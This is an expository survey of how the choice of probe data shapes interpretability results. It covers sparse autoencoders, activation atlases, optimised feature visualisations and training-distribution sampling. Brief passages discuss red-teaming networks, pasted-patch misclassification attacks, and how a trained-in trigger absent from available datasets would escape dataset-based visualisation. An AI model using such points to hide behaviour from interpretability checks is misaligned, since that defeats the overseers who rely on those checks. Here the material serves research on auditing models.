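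The low similarity shows that reasonable datasets can give different vectors for the same concept in the same network. The two vectors might still identify ceilings in the same images, because neurons often carry overlapping information and several quite different directions might separate ceilings from everything else. Using Pascal's "ceiling" vector to find ceilings in ADE20k would test this more directly.

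Pascal and ADE20k differ in how often objects appear and how they are shown. Dogs are in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, so a random sample of 10,000 images would include about 1,200 with dogs from Pascal and 50 from ADE20k. An activation atlas built from Pascal would probably give dogs much more space, even though both samples would contain some. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

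Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose distribution resembles that of the training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest replacing the network's final layer with a new one, trained on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer should succeed if the probe images resemble the training images. It matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a separate bird classifier whose probe and training images came from the same source.

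This advice is hard to follow for methods that need labelled objects, because few large datasets have such labels. It also doesn't suit every purpose. The researchers' results imply that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset, so studying how a network handles unusual photographs requires a probe dataset of unusual photographs. The researchers also tested each method in only one setting, so the share of labels that change could be quite different for other networks.

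### Sparse autoencoders trained on web text and on chat

An experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small conversational model, isolated the effect of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) training data. Two SAEs were trained on activations from the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of text. One used the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each SAE explained more of the variation in activations on the kind of text it was trained on.

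| SAE's training text | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on the Pile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 81% | 74% |
| The Pile | 75% | 81% |

These averages differ by only about six or seven percentage points, but the SAEs differed much more in how well their latents could rebuild a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The researchers found this direction by averaging the model's activation vectors over harmful instructions and subtracting the average over harmless ones.

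The chat SAE rebuilt the direction more accurately and with fewer latents. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most relevant latents were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. One of the Pile SAE's most relevant latents was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. A person reading the two dictionaries would probably find a refusal feature in the chat SAE but might well miss it in the Pile SAE.

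The kind of text mattered more than the amount. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the direction better than the SAE trained on four times as much text from the Pile. This is probably because web pages often discuss harmful things but rarely contain requests for help with them. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and using one for such a rare case does little to reduce the training loss.

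This experiment used one small model and only one SAE per dataset, so its result may be partly due to chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with different random starting points shared as few as 30% of their features. However, a larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on activations from two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on broad text, at every level of sparsity tested.

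O'Neill and colleagues argue that a dictionary of fixed size, trained on broad text, fills up with common and generic patterns. A narrower dataset frees entries for details such as a specific disease. Part of the advantage may instead come from the uniform format the researchers gave all the medical questions, since uniform text is probably easier to reconstruct.

### Whether a dictionary transfers from a base model to a chat model

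A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, before any further training turns it into a chat assistant. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that an SAE trained on a base model and web text does quite well on a chat model. This is evidence that SAEs depend less heavily on their data than the refusal result suggests.

One study trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each, with 2 billion tokens of general text. Switching the input from general text to conversations raised the variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%. Switching from the base model to its chat version added another 2–3%, so changing the text had the larger effect.

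The Qwen models showed little loss under either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of conversation in those models' original training data.

SAEs trained directly on the chat models and conversations did about 9% better than the transferred base SAEs, despite training on a quarter as many tokens. Whether the base SAEs performed "comparably", as the paper puts it, depends on how much that 9% matters for the task.

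Galichin and colleagues propose that chat training mostly changes when existing features become active, rather than creating new ones, which they call feature drift. In their main example, they found the 64 latents of a Gemma sparse autoencoder whose activation rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model. Only 5 of these were also in the base model's top 64. Top-activating examples from a base model may therefore be misleading about the chat model, even if the same dictionary reconstructs both models' activations.

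Their findings are compatible with the refusal result from Qwen. When they tried to rebuild Gemma's refusal direction from the 64 latents they had picked in the chat model, the best combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with it. With eight latents, the similarity was 0.30. The full dictionary of 65,536 latents might do better, but evidently no single latent, or small group of the selected ones, represented refusal.

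An SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still represent a particular direction badly. If the refusal direction accounted for 1% of a layer's variance, an SAE that lost it entirely would explain only one percentage point less variance, which most people would ignore. Someone who wants a general picture of a chat model could reasonably use a base model's SAE, but anyone studying refusal should test separately whether the SAE represents that direction.

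### The same concept in different domains

The text used to interpret a trained dictionary can cause the same problem as in BERT. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. It used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and the Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents, so both the network and the dictionary were fixed.

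They first searched for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. The best latents correctly classified about 80% of new SQuAD questions. They then tested the same latents on similar passages from another dataset, yes/no questions, equations with missing variables, and questions about the ages of celebrities and of people with ordinary names.

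In the later of the two layers tested, several of the SQuAD latents worked well on equations, and a few worked on the similar passages and on celebrities, but they did poorly on the yes/no questions. In the earlier layer, the SQuAD latents transferred worse, but other latents in the same dictionary worked well for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities. So the dictionary contained useful latents for those domains that a search using only SQuAD didn't find.

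Linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations had a similar problem. They reached about 90% on SQuAD but did badly on the celebrity questions. This suggests the difficulty isn't specific to SAEs. The model may have no single representation of answerability that covers all five datasets, or it may have one that is hard to find from a single dataset. Combining several SAE latents improved the results on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

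### Using one diverse corpus

A natural response is to use a single large corpus that contains many kinds of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give this as one reason their results may avoid the problem seen in BERT. They searched 10,000 prompts from the Pile, which combines smaller datasets of code, books, academic writing and other text, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. The 50 sets of top prompts they reported on each included text from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, with an average of about 4.3.

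A pattern shared by prompts from code, novels and academic papers probably isn't specific to one dataset. Neo and colleagues also chose neurons whose output favours one particular next word, expecting them to behave more consistently than BERT's neurons. They acknowledge that a neuron could still activate most strongly in only one kind of text.

Pooling corpora can hide how a neuron's apparent pattern depends on the dataset. For every neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from each pair of corpora and found that the two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a combined top-ten list would contain sentences from only one corpus. For neuron 221, such a list might have shown only songs or only dates, and a researcher would have seen one consistent pattern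 from an apparently diverse corpus.

It is better to keep the sources separate and make a list for each. This takes little extra computation, since the activations are the same, and readers can see immediately whether the lists agree. Separate lists also keep small sources from being left out. If fiction made up 1% of a corpus, 10,000 random prompts would include about 100 from fiction. Those might never reach a combined list, but they would be enough to fill their own.

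A broad corpus has a further disadvantage for training an SAE, which O'Neill and colleagues describe. A larger dictionary or extra text from the domain of interest might help. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead trains SAEs on text that the model itself generates, partly because unfamiliar text can lead an SAE to learn artefacts of the dataset.

### Patterns in the dataset and patterns in the network

Every activation in a visualisation is a real response of the network, but mistakes arise when someone assumes that a description based on one dataset will hold for other inputs. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 in BERT was most active for those about songs, which does not show that it detects songs in general. The narrower description may be enough for someone who only uses BERT on Quora questions.

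Sometimes a pattern comes from the dataset simply because two properties always occur together in it. In the hypothetical example of land animals and boats, suppose that every boat in the probe dataset is on water. A neuron that responds to water and a neuron that responds to boats could then have the same top-activating examples. Adding a million more photographs of boats on water wouldn't distinguish the two neurons, but adding a few photographs of boats on trailers and of empty lakes would.

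Comparing datasets therefore works best when they differ in the property under suspicion. Agreement between two collections of holiday photographs would be weak evidence, since boats are nearly always on water in both. Disagreement between large enough samples is easier to interpret, because it shows that the description doesn't hold in general, although it may still hold within one of the datasets. Random inputs are also a useful control. Raters in the BERT study found patterns in 14% of random sets, and that share would presumably be higher for a narrow dataset in which most sentences are alike.

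Another check is to change the network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Neo and colleagues did this for attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. They had GPT-4 describe the contexts in which a head helped activate a neuron. One head, for example, was active when "as" completed a phrase like "as early as", but not in "such as". When they switched off a head, the probability of the expected next word fell more in prompts where the head had been active than where it had not.

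This ties the heads' activity to the model's predictions, which a list of examples can't do. The effects were small, perhaps because other heads perform the same function. The test prompts also came from the Pile, so the experiment shows that the heads matter in that kind of text but not what they do elsewhere.

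## Whether training inputs reveal what a network has learned

A network's own training set seems like the obvious probe dataset, since it contains everything the network learned from. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues sampled training images because they wanted to know what the model had learned to recognise. They don't explain why training images should reveal that, but the reasoning probably goes like this:

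1. Training changes a network only through its responses to training inputs.
2. So every feature the network has learned is active on some of those inputs.
3. A large sample of the training set will include inputs of that kind.
4. What a feature does on those inputs describes what it does on any input.

The list runs roughly from the safest premise to the riskiest.

### How training changes the weights

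Training starts from random weights. The network processes some training inputs, a formula called the loss scores its errors, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, one input changes the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer by

Δw = −η aᵢ δⱼ

where aᵢ is neuron i's activation, δⱼ is how fast the loss would rise if neuron j's total rose, and η sets the size of the step. If neuron j's total is negative, the neuron outputs zero, and a tiny change in the total makes no difference. δⱼ is then zero as well, so a neuron's incoming weights learn nothing from an input that leaves it silent.

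This strongly supports the first premise, but some of a trained network's behaviour does not come from its training inputs. Suppose that neuron B in the two-pixel layer initially subtracted the left pixel from the right, and that every training patch was brighter on the left. B would output zero every time, so its weights would never change. After training, it would still activate for a patch that was brighter on the right.

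An account of what the network learned can reasonably leave B out, since the network never learned B's response, but anyone who wants to predict the network's behaviour needs to know about B. Weight decay, a common rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, would gradually weaken B whichever patches the network saw.

### Features left over from early training

If silent neurons don't learn, a learned feature must have been active on some training inputs while the network was learning it. But the network keeps changing after that, and a visualisation shows only the finished network. A feature could be active early in training and later fall silent on every training input.

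In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets was valid. The training data fitted two different rules, so it may not have revealed which one a network had learned. Valid sequences, such as "(())", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while invalid ones broke both rules. The researchers then tested the networks on sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A network that only counts brackets accepts these, while one that checks the nesting rejects them.

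Every network scored at least 99% on familiar sequences. On novel sequences, a few single-layer networks followed neither rule and accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar sequences, because it would accept half of the invalid ones.

Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which the network later learned to suppress on familiar inputs but not on novel ones. The shortcut persisted only in networks trained without weight decay, and many of the single-layer networks that ended up counting had gone through a similar phase. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers did not trace the circuit.

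Even if they are right, the second premise might still hold. The circuit could be active on familiar inputs while another part of the network overrides it. Recorded activations would then include the circuit's activity, although the network's answers would not show that it mattered. If the circuit is instead inactive on familiar inputs, no sample of them will reveal it, however large. The experiment is consistent with both possibilities.

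### Features that a researcher can't sample

A sample of training inputs can miss a feature because the inputs that activate it are rare. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the broader objection that analysing a network's behaviour on a particular dataset limits a tool to features that the user can sample in advance. People often justify interpretability research by saying it will help predict how networks behave on off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the training distribution rarely or never produces. Yet the tools have uncovered comparatively few previously unknown bugs. Casper and colleagues think this is partly because most tools rely on a particular dataset.

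They add that someone who already has such a dataset may learn as much by checking the network's answers on it directly. A visualisation is most useful when those answers are unknown, but one based on a dataset can't show how the network responds to inputs with features that the dataset lacks. Similarly, if someone trains a network to respond to a trigger that no available dataset contains, no visualisation built from those datasets will show the response.

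Neuroscience has had the same problem. Early research on the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. As Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, later work with more natural scenes found neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, a function that more bars and grids would never have revealed.

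The best reply to this objection is that a training set, unlike other datasets, must contain whatever taught the network a feature. If so, the objection applies only to researchers who lack the real training data or sample too little of it. I find this convincing for learned features, but it doesn't address failures on inputs unlike anything in training, which are the failures that concern Casper and colleagues most.

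Their argument also allows for new combinations of familiar features, like the red noses in *DeepXplore*. A researcher who sees the features separately might guess what would happen if they occurred together.

### Using an atlas to predict mistakes

Carter and colleagues used their activation atlases to compare two similar ImageNet classes, arranging the icons by how much more each supported one class than the other. They then looked for icons that seemed out of place. Between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", for example, the scuba end included an icon of something round, shiny and metallic that most strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its train detectors to recognise air tanks.

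Researchers can test an odd icon by pasting a picture that resembles it into a photograph of the other class and checking whether the network's classification changes. In one such test, adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as "great white shark", but a larger baseball changed the classification to "baseball". Pasting noodles onto a frying pan did less to shift the classification to "wok", which is consistent with the noodle icons being nearer the middle of the atlas.

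The ten patches' success rate rose from about 2 in 5 to about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the best size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the pasted pictures weren't working simply by covering part of the photograph.

Hardly any photographs show a baseball beside a whale, so the pasted images lie outside the training distribution. Activations from ordinary photographs therefore helped the researchers predict mistakes on very unusual ones. The 40% success rate is far higher than they would get by picking a target at random from the 1,000 classes. This is the best evidence here that a feature's role in training images can carry over to new settings.

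But the researchers chose patches that they expected to work, and they got the higher figure by picking the best placement after seeing the results. The patches also failed on most images. Carter and colleagues tested only one network. They warn that some icons have no such effect and that patches designed by an algorithm work much more reliably. Baseballs are common in the training data, so the experiment tested a familiar object in an unfamiliar place and provides little evidence about unfamiliar objects.

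### When a simplified description stops working

Visualisations simplify activations as well as sampling them, and a simplification can fit familiar inputs much better than novel ones. Friedman and colleagues measured this difference for attention heads, which give each token a query vector and a key vector. A token draws most of its information from the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query.

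The researchers first trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict which type of bracket should close next, at least ten positions after the matching one had opened. Their predictions were perfect for familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost perfect for new patterns, and about 75% accurate for nesting deeper than ten.

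They then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways, two of which used keys and queries from a sample of 1,000 training sequences. After each change, they checked whether the network still made the same predictions.

| Simplification | Fitted to sampled activations? | Result on novel sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the main directions of the keys and queries | Yes | Matches the original network less well than on familiar sequences |
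| Replace each key or query with the average of its nearest cluster | Yes | Also matches less well |
| Give all the attention to the best-matching token | No | Matches well on new patterns, but does slightly better than the original on deeper nesting |

Many visualisations simplify a network's activations. Dey and colleagues summarised them with a few main directions, and each cell of an activation atlas shows an average. When Friedman and colleagues simplified a network in a similar way, four directions were enough to reproduce nearly 100% of its original predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the simplified network often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Checking only familiar patterns would therefore not have revealed that the four directions missed something important.

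The main directions seem to have captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not finer detail. Even with eight directions, the simplified network did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training limit, while the original network still did well.

The researchers found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. They reduced one attention head at a time to 16 directions and considered only characters that the original network had predicted correctly. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest for tasks that need precise matching, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name. When the researchers simplified one particular head, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. The gap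 was smaller for spaces and common keywords, where nearby characters give more help in predicting the next one.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplifications to unfamiliar examples as well might narrow the gap, which would mean the sample is part of the problem. But they also point out that a feature can matter a great deal on novel inputs while accounting for little of the variation in activations. A method that keeps only the main directions could then discard the feature even if the sample included it, so the gap doesn't show that training inputs are a bad source of activations.

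Java functions with deeper nesting than the network had trained on showed no clear gap, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next. The networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might have larger effects. Still, the results are enough to reject the fourth premise as a general rule, at least for simplified descriptions of features.

### Predicting a rule without understanding the mechanism

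Li and colleagues showed that familiar inputs can sometimes reveal how a network will behave on novel ones. They used only familiar sequences to search for attention heads that track violations of the nesting rule, which are points in a sequence by which more brackets have closed than opened. Networks with such a head usually followed the rule on novel sequences. The researchers found a similar relationship in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions.

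Descriptions of individual heads were less reliable. On familiar sequences, the most common kind of head attended to violations if the final bracket was itself in violation, and to non-violating brackets if it wasn't. On novel sequences, a quarter of these heads consistently attended more to violations, even though none of those sequences ended in violation.

The researchers also forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, to test what their attention patterns contributed. Networks with the kind of head most common on novel sequences then got better at applying the nesting rule to those sequences. So although the presence of these heads predicted use of the rule, their attention patterns were interfering with it. On familiar sequences, the same change reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and novel sequences were only weakly correlated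 (0.24). Testing a component on training inputs may therefore reveal little about how much the network depends on it for other inputs.

Predicting the rule was also easier here than it usually would be. Unlike someone studying one large language model, the researchers knew which two rules to look for and had hundreds of networks in which to check whether the heads predicted anything.

A description can even be wrong for some of the data it was based on. The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* examines a task where a language model must work out which of two people in a sentence received something. One SAE latent seemed important when the researcher averaged over all the sentences, but the model used it only when the names came in one order. An average over a large training sample could hide many exceptions like this.

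### Three different questions

"What has the network learned?" can mean at least three things, and training inputs are better suited to some than others.

| Question | What training inputs contribute | Further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the network compute on the data? | A direct answer, apart from sampling error and simplification | A larger sample or a more detailed picture |
| What did it learn from the data? | A record of responses, but not of their origins | The untrained network, or one trained on different data |
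| What would it do on any input? | Ideas to test | Tests on other kinds of input |

In the example, neuron B outputs zero on every training patch. It learned nothing from these patches, because its weights never changed, but it would respond to any patch that was brighter on the right.

Structure in the inputs can produce structure in the activations without any learning. A network with random weights would probably give two nearly identical photographs similar activation vectors, and a map would place them together. Researchers therefore need a comparison to find out what a network learned. *Position* (2026), a paper about studying how networks change during training, suggests comparing the trained network with its random starting point.

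Changing the training data is a more direct test. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical training data improved the judgments on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, where the models tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. This shows what the models learned from the added texts, and that what they learn from one kind of text can have the opposite effect on another.

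Predicting behaviour on any input is even harder. *Position* recommends testing an explanation on inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but remove other clues. For a supposed boat detector, these could be photographs of boats on trailers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. Researchers can use a sample of training inputs to decide what to test, as they did with the atlas, but they still need to run the tests.

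### What counts as the training distribution of a language model

InceptionV1 had one fixed training set, so it was clear what a random sample of it would be. Current language models typically train on different data in several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models whose developers published the data. The smaller model first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then on another 50 billion to help it handle long documents.

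The model was then trained as an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of this procedure, lists 2.1 million example conversations and tasks, followed by 150,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other. About 300,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

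Sampling all these stages in proportion to their size would leave out almost everything specific to the assistant. If the 2.1 million examples average 1,000 tokens each, they make up about 0.035% of the total. A random sample of a million tokens would then contain about 350 tokens from this stage, less than one typical example, while roughly 97% of the sample would come from the first stage. Yet the small stages determine much of how the assistant behaves, so a stage's share of the training data is a poor guide to its importance.

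The rejected answers in the answer pairs are also training inputs, even though training uses them to make similar answers less likely. A sample of good conversations would omit them.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have a fixed set of inputs at all. In the version used by *WildTrace* (2026), an Olmo 3 model produces eight answers to each prompt. Training then compares each answer's score with the average for its group:

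Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r₈)/8

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage before any rescaling. If three of eight answers are right and score 1, and the other five score 0, the right answers have an advantage of 0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores do not change the model.

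A published list of prompts may include some that taught the model nothing, so *WildTrace* recorded which prompts had produced non-zero advantages. A list of prompts also omits the answers that the model learned from. Those answers came from earlier versions of the model, so the finished version might rarely produce them.

### Whether web text is enough for studying an assistant

A sample of web text could still be adequate if the later stages of training changed little inside the model. Laubrock cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who found that the representations a model learns in pretraining largely carry over to the assistant. His own results for particular judgments were similar. He trained simple classifiers to detect whether a statement was true from the activations of six base models and their assistant versions. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate for every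 model, but several of the base models didn't use this information in their answers until after the later training.

Web text may be a reasonable source for studying what an assistant represents, but a poorer one for studying how it uses those representations to produce an answer. The two aren't fully separate. When Laubrock swapped activations between versions of a model, the change in answers came mainly from the positions after the statement, but the statement's own activations also contributed in the earlier layers.

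Ordinary web text lacks the special tokens that mark the start and end of each turn in a conversation. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that these tokens are important in chat models. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of latents for two models but gives each latent a separate direction in each model.

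Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a mixture of web and chat data. They found latents specific to the chat model that respond to false information, personal questions and various reasons for refusing a request. They also found that the standard training method often mislabels shared latents as specific to the chat model, so chat training may not have created a latent that looks new.

In special cases, a model's activations on text unrelated to its fine-tuning can reveal what it was fine-tuned on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. For each model, it averaged the change in activations after fine-tuning over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary text samples. Words associated with these average changes often indicated the subject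 of the fine-tuning. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

This result is an exception to the idea that finding out what a network has learned requires inputs like its training data. However, the effect mostly disappeared when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary text. The paper therefore warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for models given normal chat training, which covers many subjects.

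### What can stand in for unpublished data

Training data is among the subjects AI companies are least open about, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Researchers who study these companies' models usually have to use a substitute, and a different one for each stage.

| Stage | Possible substitute | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web text and other documents | Public web collections | Private sources and the developer's choice of proportions |
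| Example conversations | Public chat logs, with the model's own turn markers | Examples written specially for the model |
| Pairs of answers | Public collections of preferred and rejected answers | The developer's own standards for a good answer |
| Reinforcement learning | New answers from the finished model | Mistakes that training has made rare |

A model can also generate its own sample, since its output should resemble its training data. *FaithfulSAE* did this by giving models only the token that marks the start of a text and recording the output. Gemma 2B's sample contained 93% of its vocabulary, but only 0.4% of the vocabulary ever appeared as the first token, which limits the variety of openings.

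In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer latents that were often active on random strings of tokens, which the paper treats as a sign of spurious features. But retraining these SAEs from a different random start generally changed more of their latents than it did for SAEs trained on two public web collections. The two models with no reduction in spurious latents were from the Pythia family, which was trained on one of those collections. This hints that a model's own text is more useful when its real training data is unavailable, although two models aren't much evidence.

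The paper didn't test assistants or reasoning models. Starting these models with no prompt would probably not produce the conversations that matter most, so a researcher would have to supply prompts and would again be choosing a distribution of inputs.

Researchers could use models with published training data to measure how much visualisations lose when they are built from substitute data. For Olmo 3, they could build visualisations from samples of each stage of its training data, build the same ones from public substitutes, and compare the two. The developers released smaller samples of the data for cheaper experiments, including 150 billion tokens for the first stage. Close agreement would give some reason to trust substitutes for other models with similar training, but it wouldn't show what a company's private data contains.

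## Inputs generated to reach what a dataset misses

Training sets and public substitutes contain only inputs that someone has already collected. Researchers can also generate an input to provoke a response that no collected input provokes. The icons in an activation atlas are generated images, but each depicts an average of sampled activations. Other generation methods need only a small sample or none.

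### Making an image by optimisation

As Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization*, the researcher first chooses an objective, which is the number to increase. It could be one neuron's activation at one position, the same neuron's activation across the whole image, or the score for a class. The researcher then starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

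x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the objective, ∇ₓa(x) gives the effect of each pixel on the objective, and η sets the step size. Training uses similar steps to adjust the weights instead of the inputs.

In the two-pixel layer, neuron B subtracts the left pixel from the right. For the patch (0.4, 0.5), it outputs 0.1. Steps of 0.1 turn this patch into (0.3, 0.6), then (0.2, 0.7), and after five steps into (0, 1), which activates B as strongly as any patch can. This would work even if every patch in the probe dataset were brighter on the left. But it wouldn't work from (0.6, 0.4), where B outputs zero and small changes to the pixels don't affect its output, so the researcher might need to try several starting points.

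In a real network, these steps alone produce images full of fine noise, which activate the neuron strongly but look like nothing recognisable. Olah and colleagues describe three main ways to make the images more natural, known as regularisation:

- Penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image, reduces the noise but also discourages real edges.
- Randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the image before each step favours patterns that still activate the neuron after small changes.
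- Building the image with a model trained on real pictures gives the most realistic results, but it can be unclear which details come from that model and which from the network under study.

For most of their own images, they took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. They also adjusted broad and fine patterns in the image instead of individual pixels, which seemed to give better results.

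*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies a version of the method to SAE latents and also shows the 20 real images that most activate each latent.

### Separating a cause from what accompanies it

Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a neuron's response from what occurs alongside the cause. For example, top-activating photographs can't show whether a neuron responds to water or to boats if every boat in the dataset is on water. If the neuron responds to water, optimising an image for it should produce waves without a boat, because adding a boat wouldn't increase the activation.

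This argument is convincing in principle, but Olah and colleagues support it with selected pictures and no measurements. It also weakens as the regularisation gets stronger. For example, if the regulariser is a model trained on photographs of boats on water, it might well put the boat back into the generated image.

A single optimised image can also be misleading. One image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Generating several images together and rewarding differences between them produced some without eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon that looked a little like fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. However, rewarding differences can introduce irrelevant details.

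*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) takes a related approach to SAE latents. Top-activating images show where the relevant evidence is, but not which aspect of it a latent represents. The paper proposes changing a latent's contribution to the activations, then reconstructing an image from the result to show what changed.

### How well people predict a unit's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict how a unit in InceptionV1 will respond. Participants looked at reference images for a unit, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. The references were either ImageNet photographs or images optimised with Olah and colleagues' method.

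| Experiment | References for each unit | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with optimised images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (10 people) | Nine with high activation, nine with low | 92% | 82% |
| Second (23 people) | Nine with high activation, nine with low | 91% | 72% |
| Second (23 people) | One with high activation | 73% | 64% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people who saw no references did little better. The optimised images were therefore informative, but less so than ordinary photographs. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units researchers had picked as easy to interpret gave similar results to random ones.

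The experiment's design probably favoured photographs, because the references and the test images came from the same dataset. If boats were always on water in that dataset, photographs of boats on water would help people choose correctly whether the unit responded to boats or to water. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant for natural inputs. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a unit usually does, but the experiment didn't test whether optimised images help with inputs that the dataset lacks. Testing this would require images such as boats on trailers.

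Both accuracies are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the test photographs came from opposite ends of each unit's range and Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could.

### Whether a network processes optimised images normally

An optimised image might produce a high activation in a different way than a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* by optimising images for the classes that InceptionV1 recognises and comparing each layer's activations for these images with its activations for photographs. On their similarity scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes.

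The optimised images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, which means that an optimised image of a cat had no more in common with a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza did. The scores rose in the last third, where some increase is expected because the optimisation targets the final layer.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how networks process natural ones. Their evidence is strong for the images they tested, but they optimised only for units in the last layer. Images optimised for a unit in an earlier layer might produce more natural activations up to that layer.

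They also prove that a unit's strongest and weakest inputs don't determine how it responds to other inputs. For example, a new neuron in the two-pixel layer could multiply the difference between left and right by 10, subtract 9, and output zero if the result is negative. This neuron and neuron A both reach their maximum of 1 at the patch (1, 0), so optimisation would give the same picture for both. But for the patch (0.8, 0.2), A outputs 0.6 and the new neuron outputs zero.

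Geirhos and colleagues show that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of even which extreme another input's activation will be closer to. This result concerns the worst case. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance, so optimised images evidently give some information about many real units. Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that the optimised images became misleading while the networks' answers barely changed. They recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion, and always combining them with examples from a dataset.

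### A network trained on a narrow game

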